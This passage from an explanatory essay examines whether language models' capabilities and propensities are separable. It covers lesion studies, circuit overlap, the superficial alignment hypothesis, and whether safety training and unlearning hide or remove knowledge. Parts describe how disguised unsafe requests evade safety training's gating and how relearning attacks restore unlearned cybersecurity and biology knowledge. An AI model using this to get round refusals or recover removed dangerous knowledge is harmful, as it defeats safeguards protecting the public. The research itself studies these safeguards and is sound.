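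The network learned 40 words. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with layers of ten units between and beside them. Cutting connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to a "clean-up" layer, which helped the network settle on an exact meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words had more features of meaning and so relied more on the clean-up layer, while abstract words relied more on the connections from the letters.

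Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is largely about the word "module". The two sites of damage contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so one could call them modules. But given Plaut's result, a double dissociation between writing French and choosing to write it would show only that the two rely on some parts of the network to different degrees. That could be true even if no part were used exclusively for either.

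The opposite error is possible too. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and reports that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules.

A dissociation alone therefore doesn't show that a network has separate parts for two things. Researchers also have to rule out that the network learned one better than the other. Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden units on items that followed a rule and items that did not, varying how often each appeared. When the networks were damaged, the items they had learned first were usually the last they lost. Damage spread across a whole network with no modules could even produce a strong double dissociation between rare regular items and frequent irregular ones. Post-training may rehearse a habit such as polite refusal far more often than most skills,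 which could make the habit look separate when it is only better learned.

In very small networks, a single unit can have such a large effect that it acts as a module by itself. Damaging single units can then produce apparent double dissociations that disappear in larger networks. Plaut found that lesions of the same size varied in their effects, so any one lesion is a poor guide. Researchers should therefore repeat an intervention at many sites and compare it with random changes of equal size. They also need to show that the parts they identify are enough to perform the function, because damaging some parts can disrupt a behaviour that also depends on others.

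Even then, the argument is what Davies calls an inference to the best explanation, which can support one theory over others without proving it. One-way dissociations can also contribute to such an argument. The psychologist Nick Chater points out that a one-way dissociation is a powerful constraint if whole classes of models cannot reproduce it.

### Formal and functional language

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) applies this reasoning to formal and functional competence in language models. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Functional competence means using language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Some neuroscientists think the human brain has a network for formal competence separate from the regions for reasoning,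 although others dispute this. Mahowald and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models might do better with a similar division, which training could produce without anyone building it in.

The researchers chose five formal and five functional tasks and five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task almost alone. In the agreement task, the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with a plural verb such as "are". The researchers also ran it on "The key on the cabinet" and saved the activations. They then ran it on the plural version again, but replaced everything passing along connections outside the candidate circuit with the saved activations from the singular version. If the model still preferred "are", the circuit was enough. They measured this by its faithfulness:

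F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the whole model's score, m_C is its score when only the circuit carries the original input, and m_∅ is its score when nothing does. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, adding connections in order of estimated importance. Replacing activations with those from a similar sentence is safer than setting them to zero, which can push the network into a state it never normally enters and harm its performance for unrelated reasons.

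The circuits for formal tasks shared few of their connections, though they should share most of them if the models had a distinct region for formal language. Overlap here is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. These figures are low but well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2% of a model's connections would overlap by only about 0.01. The overlap was 0.43 for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to.

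Every circuit also included every layer's MLP, but leaving out the connections common to every circuit lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Circuits for bare arithmetic and for repeating random tokens still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, so the overlap did not arise just because the functional tasks were in English.

A different comparison gave some support to a division. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. When a circuit for one kind of task ran the other kind, the median was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks ended up together. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components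 or single neurons instead of connections.

Hanna and colleagues regard this second measure as valid and important because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. Its results support a division of roles more than a division into separate components. But a median of 0.14 means that a typical circuit recovers little of another task's performance, even when both tasks are in the same category, so most of each circuit seems specific to one task. Hanna and colleagues also warn that a threshold other than 0.85 might change the results.

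All ten tasks in the study test capabilities, so it offers only a method for studying propensity. In the example about tides, one circuit would have to explain how the model's response changes when a request for French is added to the question. Another would have to explain how the model chooses the right French word once it has started answering. Researchers could then measure how much the two circuits overlap and test whether disabling either one leaves the other working.

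## The superficial alignment hypothesis

Developers pretrain a model on trillions of tokens and post-train it on far fewer. This suggests that a model might get its capabilities from pretraining and its propensities from post-training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed a similar idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, here meaning post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

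Pretraining text includes questions from exam papers, forum threads and interviews, so a base model can continue a question in any of these styles. According to the hypothesis, post-training mostly makes the helpful answer the model's usual style. This is a claim about when a model learns things, and any conclusion about how the weights are organised requires a further argument.

If the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves in the style of a helpful assistant. People compared the model's replies to 300 test prompts with those of other models, and rated them equal to or better than the replies of GPT-4, then the best model available, in 43% of cases.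 The model also did better than one of the same size that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on another group's 52,000 examples.

Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed how to respond to a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. A few examples had therefore greatly increased the model's propensity to respond safely, but had not made it reliable.

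### Few examples, few parameters, or only a prompt

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that even fine-tuning base models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems for given titles, made them follow other kinds of instructions. Adjusting a base model's output probabilities with a simple set of rules had the same effect.

Other researchers have supported the hypothesis by training very few parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 added ones. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of equally few parameters reached only 83%. The model had already been through some post-training, and Morris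 and colleagues also cite another group's starting score of 88%, which would make the gain much smaller. But training the 13 parameters also raised the model's average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the model's parameters were trained.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for weights chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them could recover up to half of the performance gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95%.

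Researchers can also change only the prompt and leave the weights alone. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, began by comparing a base model, Llama-2-7b, with the chat model its developers had made from it. For each token in the chat model's replies to 1,000 prompts, they checked what the base model would have predicted at that point. The chat model's token was the base model's most probable token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

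These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because at each position the base model is given the chat model's reply up to that point. One different token can also decide a whole reply. For example, a reply that opens with "I cannot" will probably be a refusal, even if the two models agree on every word after that.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt, two strong base models matched or beat their post-trained versions in the researchers' own tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the same prompt on more base models. Most did fairly well on the first question of a conversation, though not as well as their post-trained versions. They did much worse on follow-up questions, probably because the sample answers didn't include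 any follow-ups.

### What a little post-training leaves out

The LIMA experiment relied on people's preferences between replies, which may reward style more than substance. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8b on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

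Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on increasing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. The score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. Under this law, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor. On maths and multi-step questions, mistakes of format levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes of reasoning kept falling for as long as there was more data.

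Another experiment used questions about 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended. Each event had a direct question and a harder one that required combining the event with another fact. When the prompt described the event, the base model answered 34% of the harder questions correctly, and a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71% correctly. Post-training improved the model's use of information it could not have learned in pretraining.

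Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and their results are strong evidence against that. The results are weaker evidence that the later examples taught new capabilities, because a base model that already solves a kind of problem one time in ten may need thousands of examples to solve it nine times in ten. Raghavendra and colleagues leave open whether the models improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively.

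Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked inside the network for the limits of the hypothesis. They froze every layer of the base Llama-2 models except the output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the probabilities of the corresponding chat model. Chen and colleagues count whatever the output layer can learn on its own as superficial, because the earlier layers are the ones that relate tokens to one another.

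| Test and model size | Base model | New output layer only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful replies, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Maths problems solved, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Maths problems solved, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new output layer removed all the harmful replies. On average, it recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in maths and 78% of their gain in truthful answers. In one maths problem about the price of pastries, the model with the new output layer set out its working step by step, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

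The new output layer also recovered more than half of the gain in maths, so this result does not show that the habit of avoiding harm is in the output layer and the skill at maths is in the layers before it. A model that refuses harmful requests but still answers maths problems has to tell the two apart, and its output layer can do this only if the activations it receives already differ between them. The habit therefore depends on the earlier layers as well. The output layer is also large. In Llama-2-7b it has about 131 million weights, ten million times as many parameters as Morris and colleagues trained.

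### Task complexity

"Superficial" means something different depending on whether one counts examples, counts parameters or picks out a layer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces all three meanings with a single measure, the length of a computer program.

A task T consists of a set of inputs x, the probability of each input, and a rule S(x, y) that scores an output y. For GSM8K, x is a word problem, y is an answer, and S is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs:

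score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of the word problems unaided would have to contain a great deal about English and arithmetic. It could be far shorter if it could run a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define a second quantity for programs that have free use of the weights θ:

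C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small, even at high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as small, so they plot the whole curve of score against length.

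No general method can find the shortest program for a task, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on the shortest program's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways, which match the three kinds of support for the hypothesis. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and some contain a small set of added weights. Each added weight usually takes 16 bits. The text is compressed using the model itself, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. That is one bit for a probability of a half and about ten bits for a probability of one in a thousand. Standard Python libraries don't count toward a program's length.

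The researchers used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. Without help, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. If this program uses a prompt, as most of the shortest ones do, 3,704 of those bits are the script for running it and only about 650 relate to maths, so the program's length overstates what the model lacked. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

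The last few points of accuracy require much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits. The SmolLM3 base model needed a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its plateau of 58.4%. That is roughly enough to store 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program in effect contains a complete replacement for the model. This upper bound is probably very loose. The training data compress to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored them and repeated the training exactly should in principle produce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length.

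Vergara-Browne and colleagues then measured the same curves for the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. Programs longer than about 10⁴ bits scored hardly any better. Scores also rose overall, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as "do not use commas". The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. They caution that both models' post-training included training data for these two tests, which could explain part of the drop in length.

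This account can accommodate the earlier objections. The steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues observed would be expected if a higher δ requires a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a single layer can learn.

### From little information to separate parts

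Someone who hopes to find a joint between capability and propensity might use these results in an argument like this:

1. A pretrained model needs only a short program to do well on many complex tasks.
2. The pretrained weights therefore already contain most of what the tasks require, and post-training adds little.
3. The little that post-training adds is propensity, meaning which capabilities the model uses and in what style.
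4. Propensity is therefore a small, separate addition to the weights, and capability is what was there before.

There is good evidence for short programs, at least for scores somewhat below the best. The lengths are upper bounds, so the shortest programs may be even shorter. There is also good reason to think that the pretrained weights contain much of what the tasks require. Nobody has measured C(T_δ) without a model, but when Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to an Olmo3-7B with random weights, it never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version.

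Post-training may still add a lot. C(T_δ | θ) measures only the minimum needed to reach one score on one task, whereas Olmo3's developers used 45 billion tokens in post-training. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's maths score 24 percentage points above the best score from any program the researchers found for its base model.

The measurements conflict with the idea that anything requiring few bits must be a propensity. For the Olmo3-7B base model, the best maths score required about 5 × 10⁶ bits and the best IFEval score about 2.5 × 10⁷. Solving word problems is clearly a capability. Obeying an IFEval instruction to leave out commas is closer to a propensity, because any model that can write English can write some of it without commas, although other IFEval rules do take skill. If requiring fewer bits made something a propensity, maths would qualify better than following instructions. Both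 figures are upper bounds, so the order could change, but they don't separate capabilities from propensities.

Pretraining produces propensities as well as capabilities, so a model's weights contain both before post-training begins. For example, a base model's tendency to answer a question with more questions comes from the same text that taught it French.

Even if post-training added only a little, and all of it were propensity, the addition would not have to be a separate part of the network. A change can be short to describe and still affect the whole network. In Morris and colleagues' method, each trained number controls the strength of a fixed pattern of changes, and several weight matrices can share the same number, so thirteen numbers can alter weights in many layers at once. The experiment with randomly chosen weights also suggests that the addition need not be separate. A few dozen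 weights picked at random from billions would almost always miss a small component devoted to propensity, though they might still influence it from elsewhere.

Of the three toy networks that decline to name the capitals of France and Italy, only the gated network has a gate and an answer that are separate components. A program has to subtract 1 from g to make the gated network answer, and 1 from both u and v to make the blended network answer. These programs are almost equally short, so their length does not show whether the gate and the answer are separate.

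The empty network needs a program that supplies the capitals. With two countries, matching them to their capitals takes one bit. With 200 countries there are 200! possible matchings, and picking the right one takes log₂(200!), or about 1,245 bits. We can therefore use program length to tell whether a network contains a large body of answers, but not whether its gate is separate from the answers or shares every unit with them.

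### How far away a behaviour is

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a related measure to determine whether fine-tuning elicits a capability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. Let ℓ be the model's surprise, in bits, at the correct answer to a training example just before it trains on that example. Then

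EDL = Σ_i ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n × L_test

where n is the number of examples, θ_{i−1} is the weights just before example i, and L_test is the fully trained model's average surprise at new examples. EDL, the excess description length, is the useful information that the model has absorbed from the data.

Suppose two models both start with a surprise of 3 bits per answer and end with 1 bit after 100 examples. One drops to 1 bit after five examples, so its EDL is about 5 × 2 = 10 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, so its excess averages 1 bit per example and its EDL is about 100 bits. The first model probably had the capability already and only needed to be shown which of its capabilities to use. Choosing one of a thousand known skills takes only log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits.

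*Bits That Count*, which tests the idea on arithmetic, reasoning and instruction following, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. Donoway and colleagues found that first training models on multiplication in a different notation cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that needing few bits to learn a task can indicate that a model already has the capability. But the experiment compares having a capability with lacking it, rather than capability with propensity. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models with similar EDL may have very different internal representations.

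The line between present and absent is also gradual in practice. Softmax gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking a language model can produce any text. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) ask what a model can produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use. Others are rare but appear in repeated attempts. For example, a correct answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Still others require a long series of unlikely steps. Which group a behaviour falls into depends on the model, the sampling method, the way answers are checked and the available compute. In the experiment with randomly chosen weights, the recovered share of performance also rose gradually as more weights were trained.

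Task complexity is best understood as a measure of this ease of access. It applies to both maths and following instructions because in each case the program makes a desired output more probable. That output might be a correct answer that the base model gives only occasionally (a capability) or a polite reply that it could easily write but usually doesn't (a propensity). Finding that both require a program of a few million bits does not show that they involve the same mechanism, because programs of similar length can work in different ways.

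To find out, researchers would have to compare what the programs change inside the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues first tried to study adaptation this way, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into features. They gave up after some months because autoencoders trained on the same version of a model found vastly different features.

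## Whether safety training suppresses capabilities or removes them

One way to see what fine-tuning changes is to fine-tune a network small enough to take apart. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained a small transformer on several tasks, one of which was to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In some versions it practised almost entirely on the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. A network can do this without learning to count b's at all:

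output = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the number of a's in x and g(n) = n + 1

Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of a capability from pretraining. In one experiment, a fine-tuned network no longer counted a's in its outputs, but probes could still read the number of a's from its activations. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the counting and impaired the skill learned in fine-tuning.

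This result came from making small adjustments to the weights, as fine-tuning usually does. When Jain and colleagues made the adjustments ten times larger and left the shortcut in the data, the probes did worse, so fine-tuning can damage the underlying skill.

They also retrained the networks to count a's. A control network that had never learned this needed about 4,500 steps. Networks that had practised counting both letters in pretraining recovered the ability in 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut, where the wrapper was easiest to find, took about 3,000 steps and so had the smallest advantage over the control.

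In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models that write short children's stories to stop writing plot twists, and compared them with a control model whose pretraining stories had no twists. Under one protocol, 12% of each model's stories had a twist. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 300 steps it was 69% and 44%, and after 3,000 steps the control was slightly ahead, with 81% against 75%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The fine-tuned model's early lead is plausible, since other protocols gave a similar one, but its size is uncertain.

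Jain and colleagues count a capability as present if a simple linear readout can recover the right answer from some layer. This is a looser test than the standard analysis, which looks only at outputs. It also treats information in the activations as a skill, though a network whose activations encode whether a story has a twist may still be unable to write one.

### How safety training changes a network

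Safety training differs from the counting task because the model should keep using its skills for most requests. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial requests that each combine a task with an object. Designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is dangerous, so the network has to consider both the task and the object. The researchers trained networks to carry out safe requests and to give a fixed empty reply to unsafe ones.

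Three different training methods, including one designed for unlearning, had much the same effect. Each made small changes to the MLP weights, and these changes mainly affected unsafe requests. A weight matrix W turns an activation x into Wx, and its null space is the set of activations for which Wx = 0. The training moved unsafe requests towards the null space, so less of their content passed through W, and safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. The researchers report similar clustering in Llama models.

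The effect of the change therefore depends largely on the model recognising a request as unsafe. When people disguise an unsafe request, the activations it produces can be closer to those of safe requests. The added transformation then has little effect, and the model processes the request as it would any other, which could not happen if the training had deleted the skill.

The gate need not be a small set of neurons. A common safety method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more probable than the other. Andrew Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO makes models less toxic mainly by quieting a few "toxic" neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in four models. They wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

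MLP output = Σ_i m_i v_i

Here v_i is the fixed list of numbers that neuron i can add to the activations, and m_i is how strongly the neuron fires. The researchers trained a probe to find a direction for toxicity and picked the 256 neurons whose v_i pointed most closely along it. Then, in each pre-DPO model, they set only these neurons to their average firing strength after DPO.

If the earlier explanation were complete, changing the 256 neurons would have reproduced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the neurons lowered it only to 0.488, about 3% of DPO's reduction. The share was 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in the much smaller GPT-2 Medium.

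DPO shifted the firing of neurons throughout the MLP layers. Slightly more than half of them moved away from the toxic direction and the rest moved towards it, leaving a small net reduction. Adjusting all the neurons that had moved away lowered toxicity by more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and by nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. The lists v_i barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between those before DPO and those after, where 1 means the same direction. The neurons could still write what they wrote before, but fired in different proportions.

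"Wrapper" is a slightly misleading word here, because DPO makes small changes across many neurons. In the counting network, a researcher could remove the new habit by deleting a dozen neurons. No equally small set of neurons accounts for the lower toxicity of these language models, though the small shifts have a common direction.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Safety training aims to stop a model from using certain knowledge. Unlearning is training that aims to delete that knowledge while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Developers might want to delete private facts about a person or material useful for making weapons.

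Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined what several common unlearning methods do to individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's influence on a fact by multiplying its activation h by the rate at which the probability P of the right answer changes with that activation:

A = h × ∂P/∂h

A neuron's influence is positive if it makes the answer more probable and negative if it makes the answer less probable. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences, but most methods mainly increased the negative ones, so the neurons that supported the fact continued to support it while others counteracted them. The measure is based on rates of change, so it predicts the effect of slightly adjusting a neuron better than the effect of removing it.

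The researchers then designed a method that penalises the growth of negative influences. They tested it by training unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and asking about the rest. In a Llama model, accuracy rose from 0% to between 18% and 68% after the older methods, and to 15% after the new one. The researchers say random guessing would score 33%, so the lower scores may not reflect any recovered knowledge, but 68% is hard to explain without it.

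Unlearning also seems to act mainly on the parts of a model's activity that are easiest to change back. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, divided activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few directions account for most of the variation, and most of the change made by unlearning was along these. Further training often reversed more than 90% of it. A simplified mathematical model gives the share of the change along direction k that t steps of training would reverse:

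recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² t)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time training has undone 95% of the change along the first, it has undone only 3% of the change along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore tried to concentrate unlearning on the low-variance directions. The results only partly support their explanation. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on a set of cybersecurity questions. A standard unlearning method lowered the score to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but further training raised it to 54.6%. When they added their technique to this method, the score after further training was almost the same, at 53.9%. When they combined their technique with two others, the score after further training was 31.6%, and general knowledge was almost unharmed.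 Some methods may therefore come much closer than others to removing a capability.

All these tests involve retraining the model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues instead tried to detect hidden knowledge from the activations alone. They gave a model questions about Harry Potter and versions of the same questions without the identifying names, then subtracted one set of activations from the other for each pair. The difference should reflect the subject rather than the question's grammar. They expected these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't.

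In all ten models tested, the differences were more tightly grouped for Harry Potter than for a set of invented authors no model could have read about. But the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, and the differences might be more scattered for questions about separate people, such as the invented authors, even if the model knew about them all.

Peleg and colleagues then applied the measure to models that had been through unlearning. Greater scatter was associated with less recovery of the knowledge when a prompt contained related examples. The rank correlation was −0.51, so differences in scatter account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The relationship was reversed in some other tests of recovery. The measure is therefore not yet a reliable test of whether knowledge is hidden or gone. Peleg and colleagues say the ideal control would be a model trained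 from scratch without material on the subject, which they considered too expensive.

### What fast relearning proves

Most of the case for hidden knowledge depends on an argument like this:

1. After unlearning, a model no longer shows a capability.
2. A little further training brings the capability back.
3. A model that had never had the capability would need much more training to acquire it.
4. The unlearned model therefore had it all along.

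The third premise needs a control, and researchers often leave one out. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) included a particularly good one in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on texts in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. The same thing happened when the hidden skill was multiplication and division.

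This resembles the comparison between the gated and empty toy networks, which give identical replies although only one contains the answers. Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something in its weights that no longer showed in its outputs.

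They then found that the advantage can be worn away by degrees. Starting from an unlearned model with weights θ, they mixed in random numbers N before training the result to copy the unlearned model's outputs:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where β sets the size of the noise and α can range from 0, which leaves the weights alone, to 1, which replaces them entirely. Larger values of α made the unwanted skill harder to relearn, and at the strongest setting the model held out as well as one that had never seen the material. Suppression and removal look from this like two ends of a scale, with many models somewhere between them.

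Even a good control does not establish that the whole capability survived. The bilingual model may have kept only some of the component knowledge, such as how Korean characters combine, and relearned the rest. Donoway and colleagues' experiment with multiplication in a different notation shows how much a related skill can speed up learning.

A researcher who can't run a control can instead leave the tested answers out of the further training. Xiao and colleagues trained on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested the other 20%, choosing the two groups so that facts in one couldn't be inferred from facts in the other. The training therefore could not have taught the model the tested facts, but it could have repaired other damage. The standard unlearning method had also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 65.1% to 52.8%, so part of the later gain may have come from the model getting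 better at answering questions in general.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Deep Ignorance*. On a widely used set of four-choice biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model could regain that habit without regaining any knowledge of biology. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

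They applied these tests to models trained with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a network's activations on a chosen subject, here biology. Further training on general text unrelated to biology quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking. Since that text did not contain the missing knowledge, the knowledge was very probably still in the weights.

### Models that never learned the material

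O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of data without the unwanted material. The stronger of two filters discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On biology questions, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Further training on unrelated text did not improve their knowledge of the filtered subject. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on biology text, over ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods.

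Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a statement published by the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". If that were true of filtered models in general, they would be an ideal control, and quick relearning would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens, and pretrained models of up to about a billion weights on the rest. In some models they also suppressed medicine during pretraining by following every 50 ordinary steps with one that adjusted the weights to make medical text less probable. They then measured how much training on medical text each model needed to predict medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered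 data.

| Model with about a billion weights | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtered by document | 0.10 million |
| Filtered by document, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtered token by token | 0.23 million |
| Filtered by document, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The model whose training data had only been filtered by document caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Anyone who saw that recovery without knowing how the model was trained might well have concluded that it had always had the knowledge.

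Much of the contrast with O'Brien and colleagues may come from what each study measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical article. That prediction also depends on vocabulary and style, which a model can probably learn quickly. On medical questions, the model with suppression still did worse than the document-filtered one at the end of the longest run. The models in the two studies also differed in size, and a document filter inevitably leaves some medical sentences in documents about other things.

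An unlearned model's head start therefore depends on which model it is compared with. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared models of 1.8 billion weights, again using medicine. To catch up with an ordinary model, a model trained with medical documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as much medical text as the unlearned model. A model trained with individual medical tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much. The head start looks minor in the first comparison, but in the second it looks like good evidence of hidden knowledge.

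Slow relearning is no more conclusive than fast relearning. Glarou and Jaggi trained two models on the same filtered text, but also suppressed medical knowledge in one of them during pretraining. That model took 20 times as long to catch up as the other. The suppression may have removed traces of medicine that got through the filter, or left the weights in a state that makes medicine harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave both possibilities open.

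A model's initial score also doesn't show whether a capability was suppressed or removed. One experiment on a smaller model compared two ways of running the suppression steps, which differed only in whether those steps shared a running record of past adjustments with ordinary training. Sharing the record raised the model's error on medical text by 11 units compared with an unfiltered model, while keeping separate records raised it by only 0.5. Yet both versions needed about 1.6 times as much medical text as a filtered model to catch up. Most of the shared version's extra error disappeared within a few steps.

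### Two halves of a dissociation

Safety training dissociates propensity from capability in one direction. It makes a model much less likely to do something but leaves most of the ability in place. A dissociation in the other direction would be a model that still tries to do something as often as before but can no longer do it.

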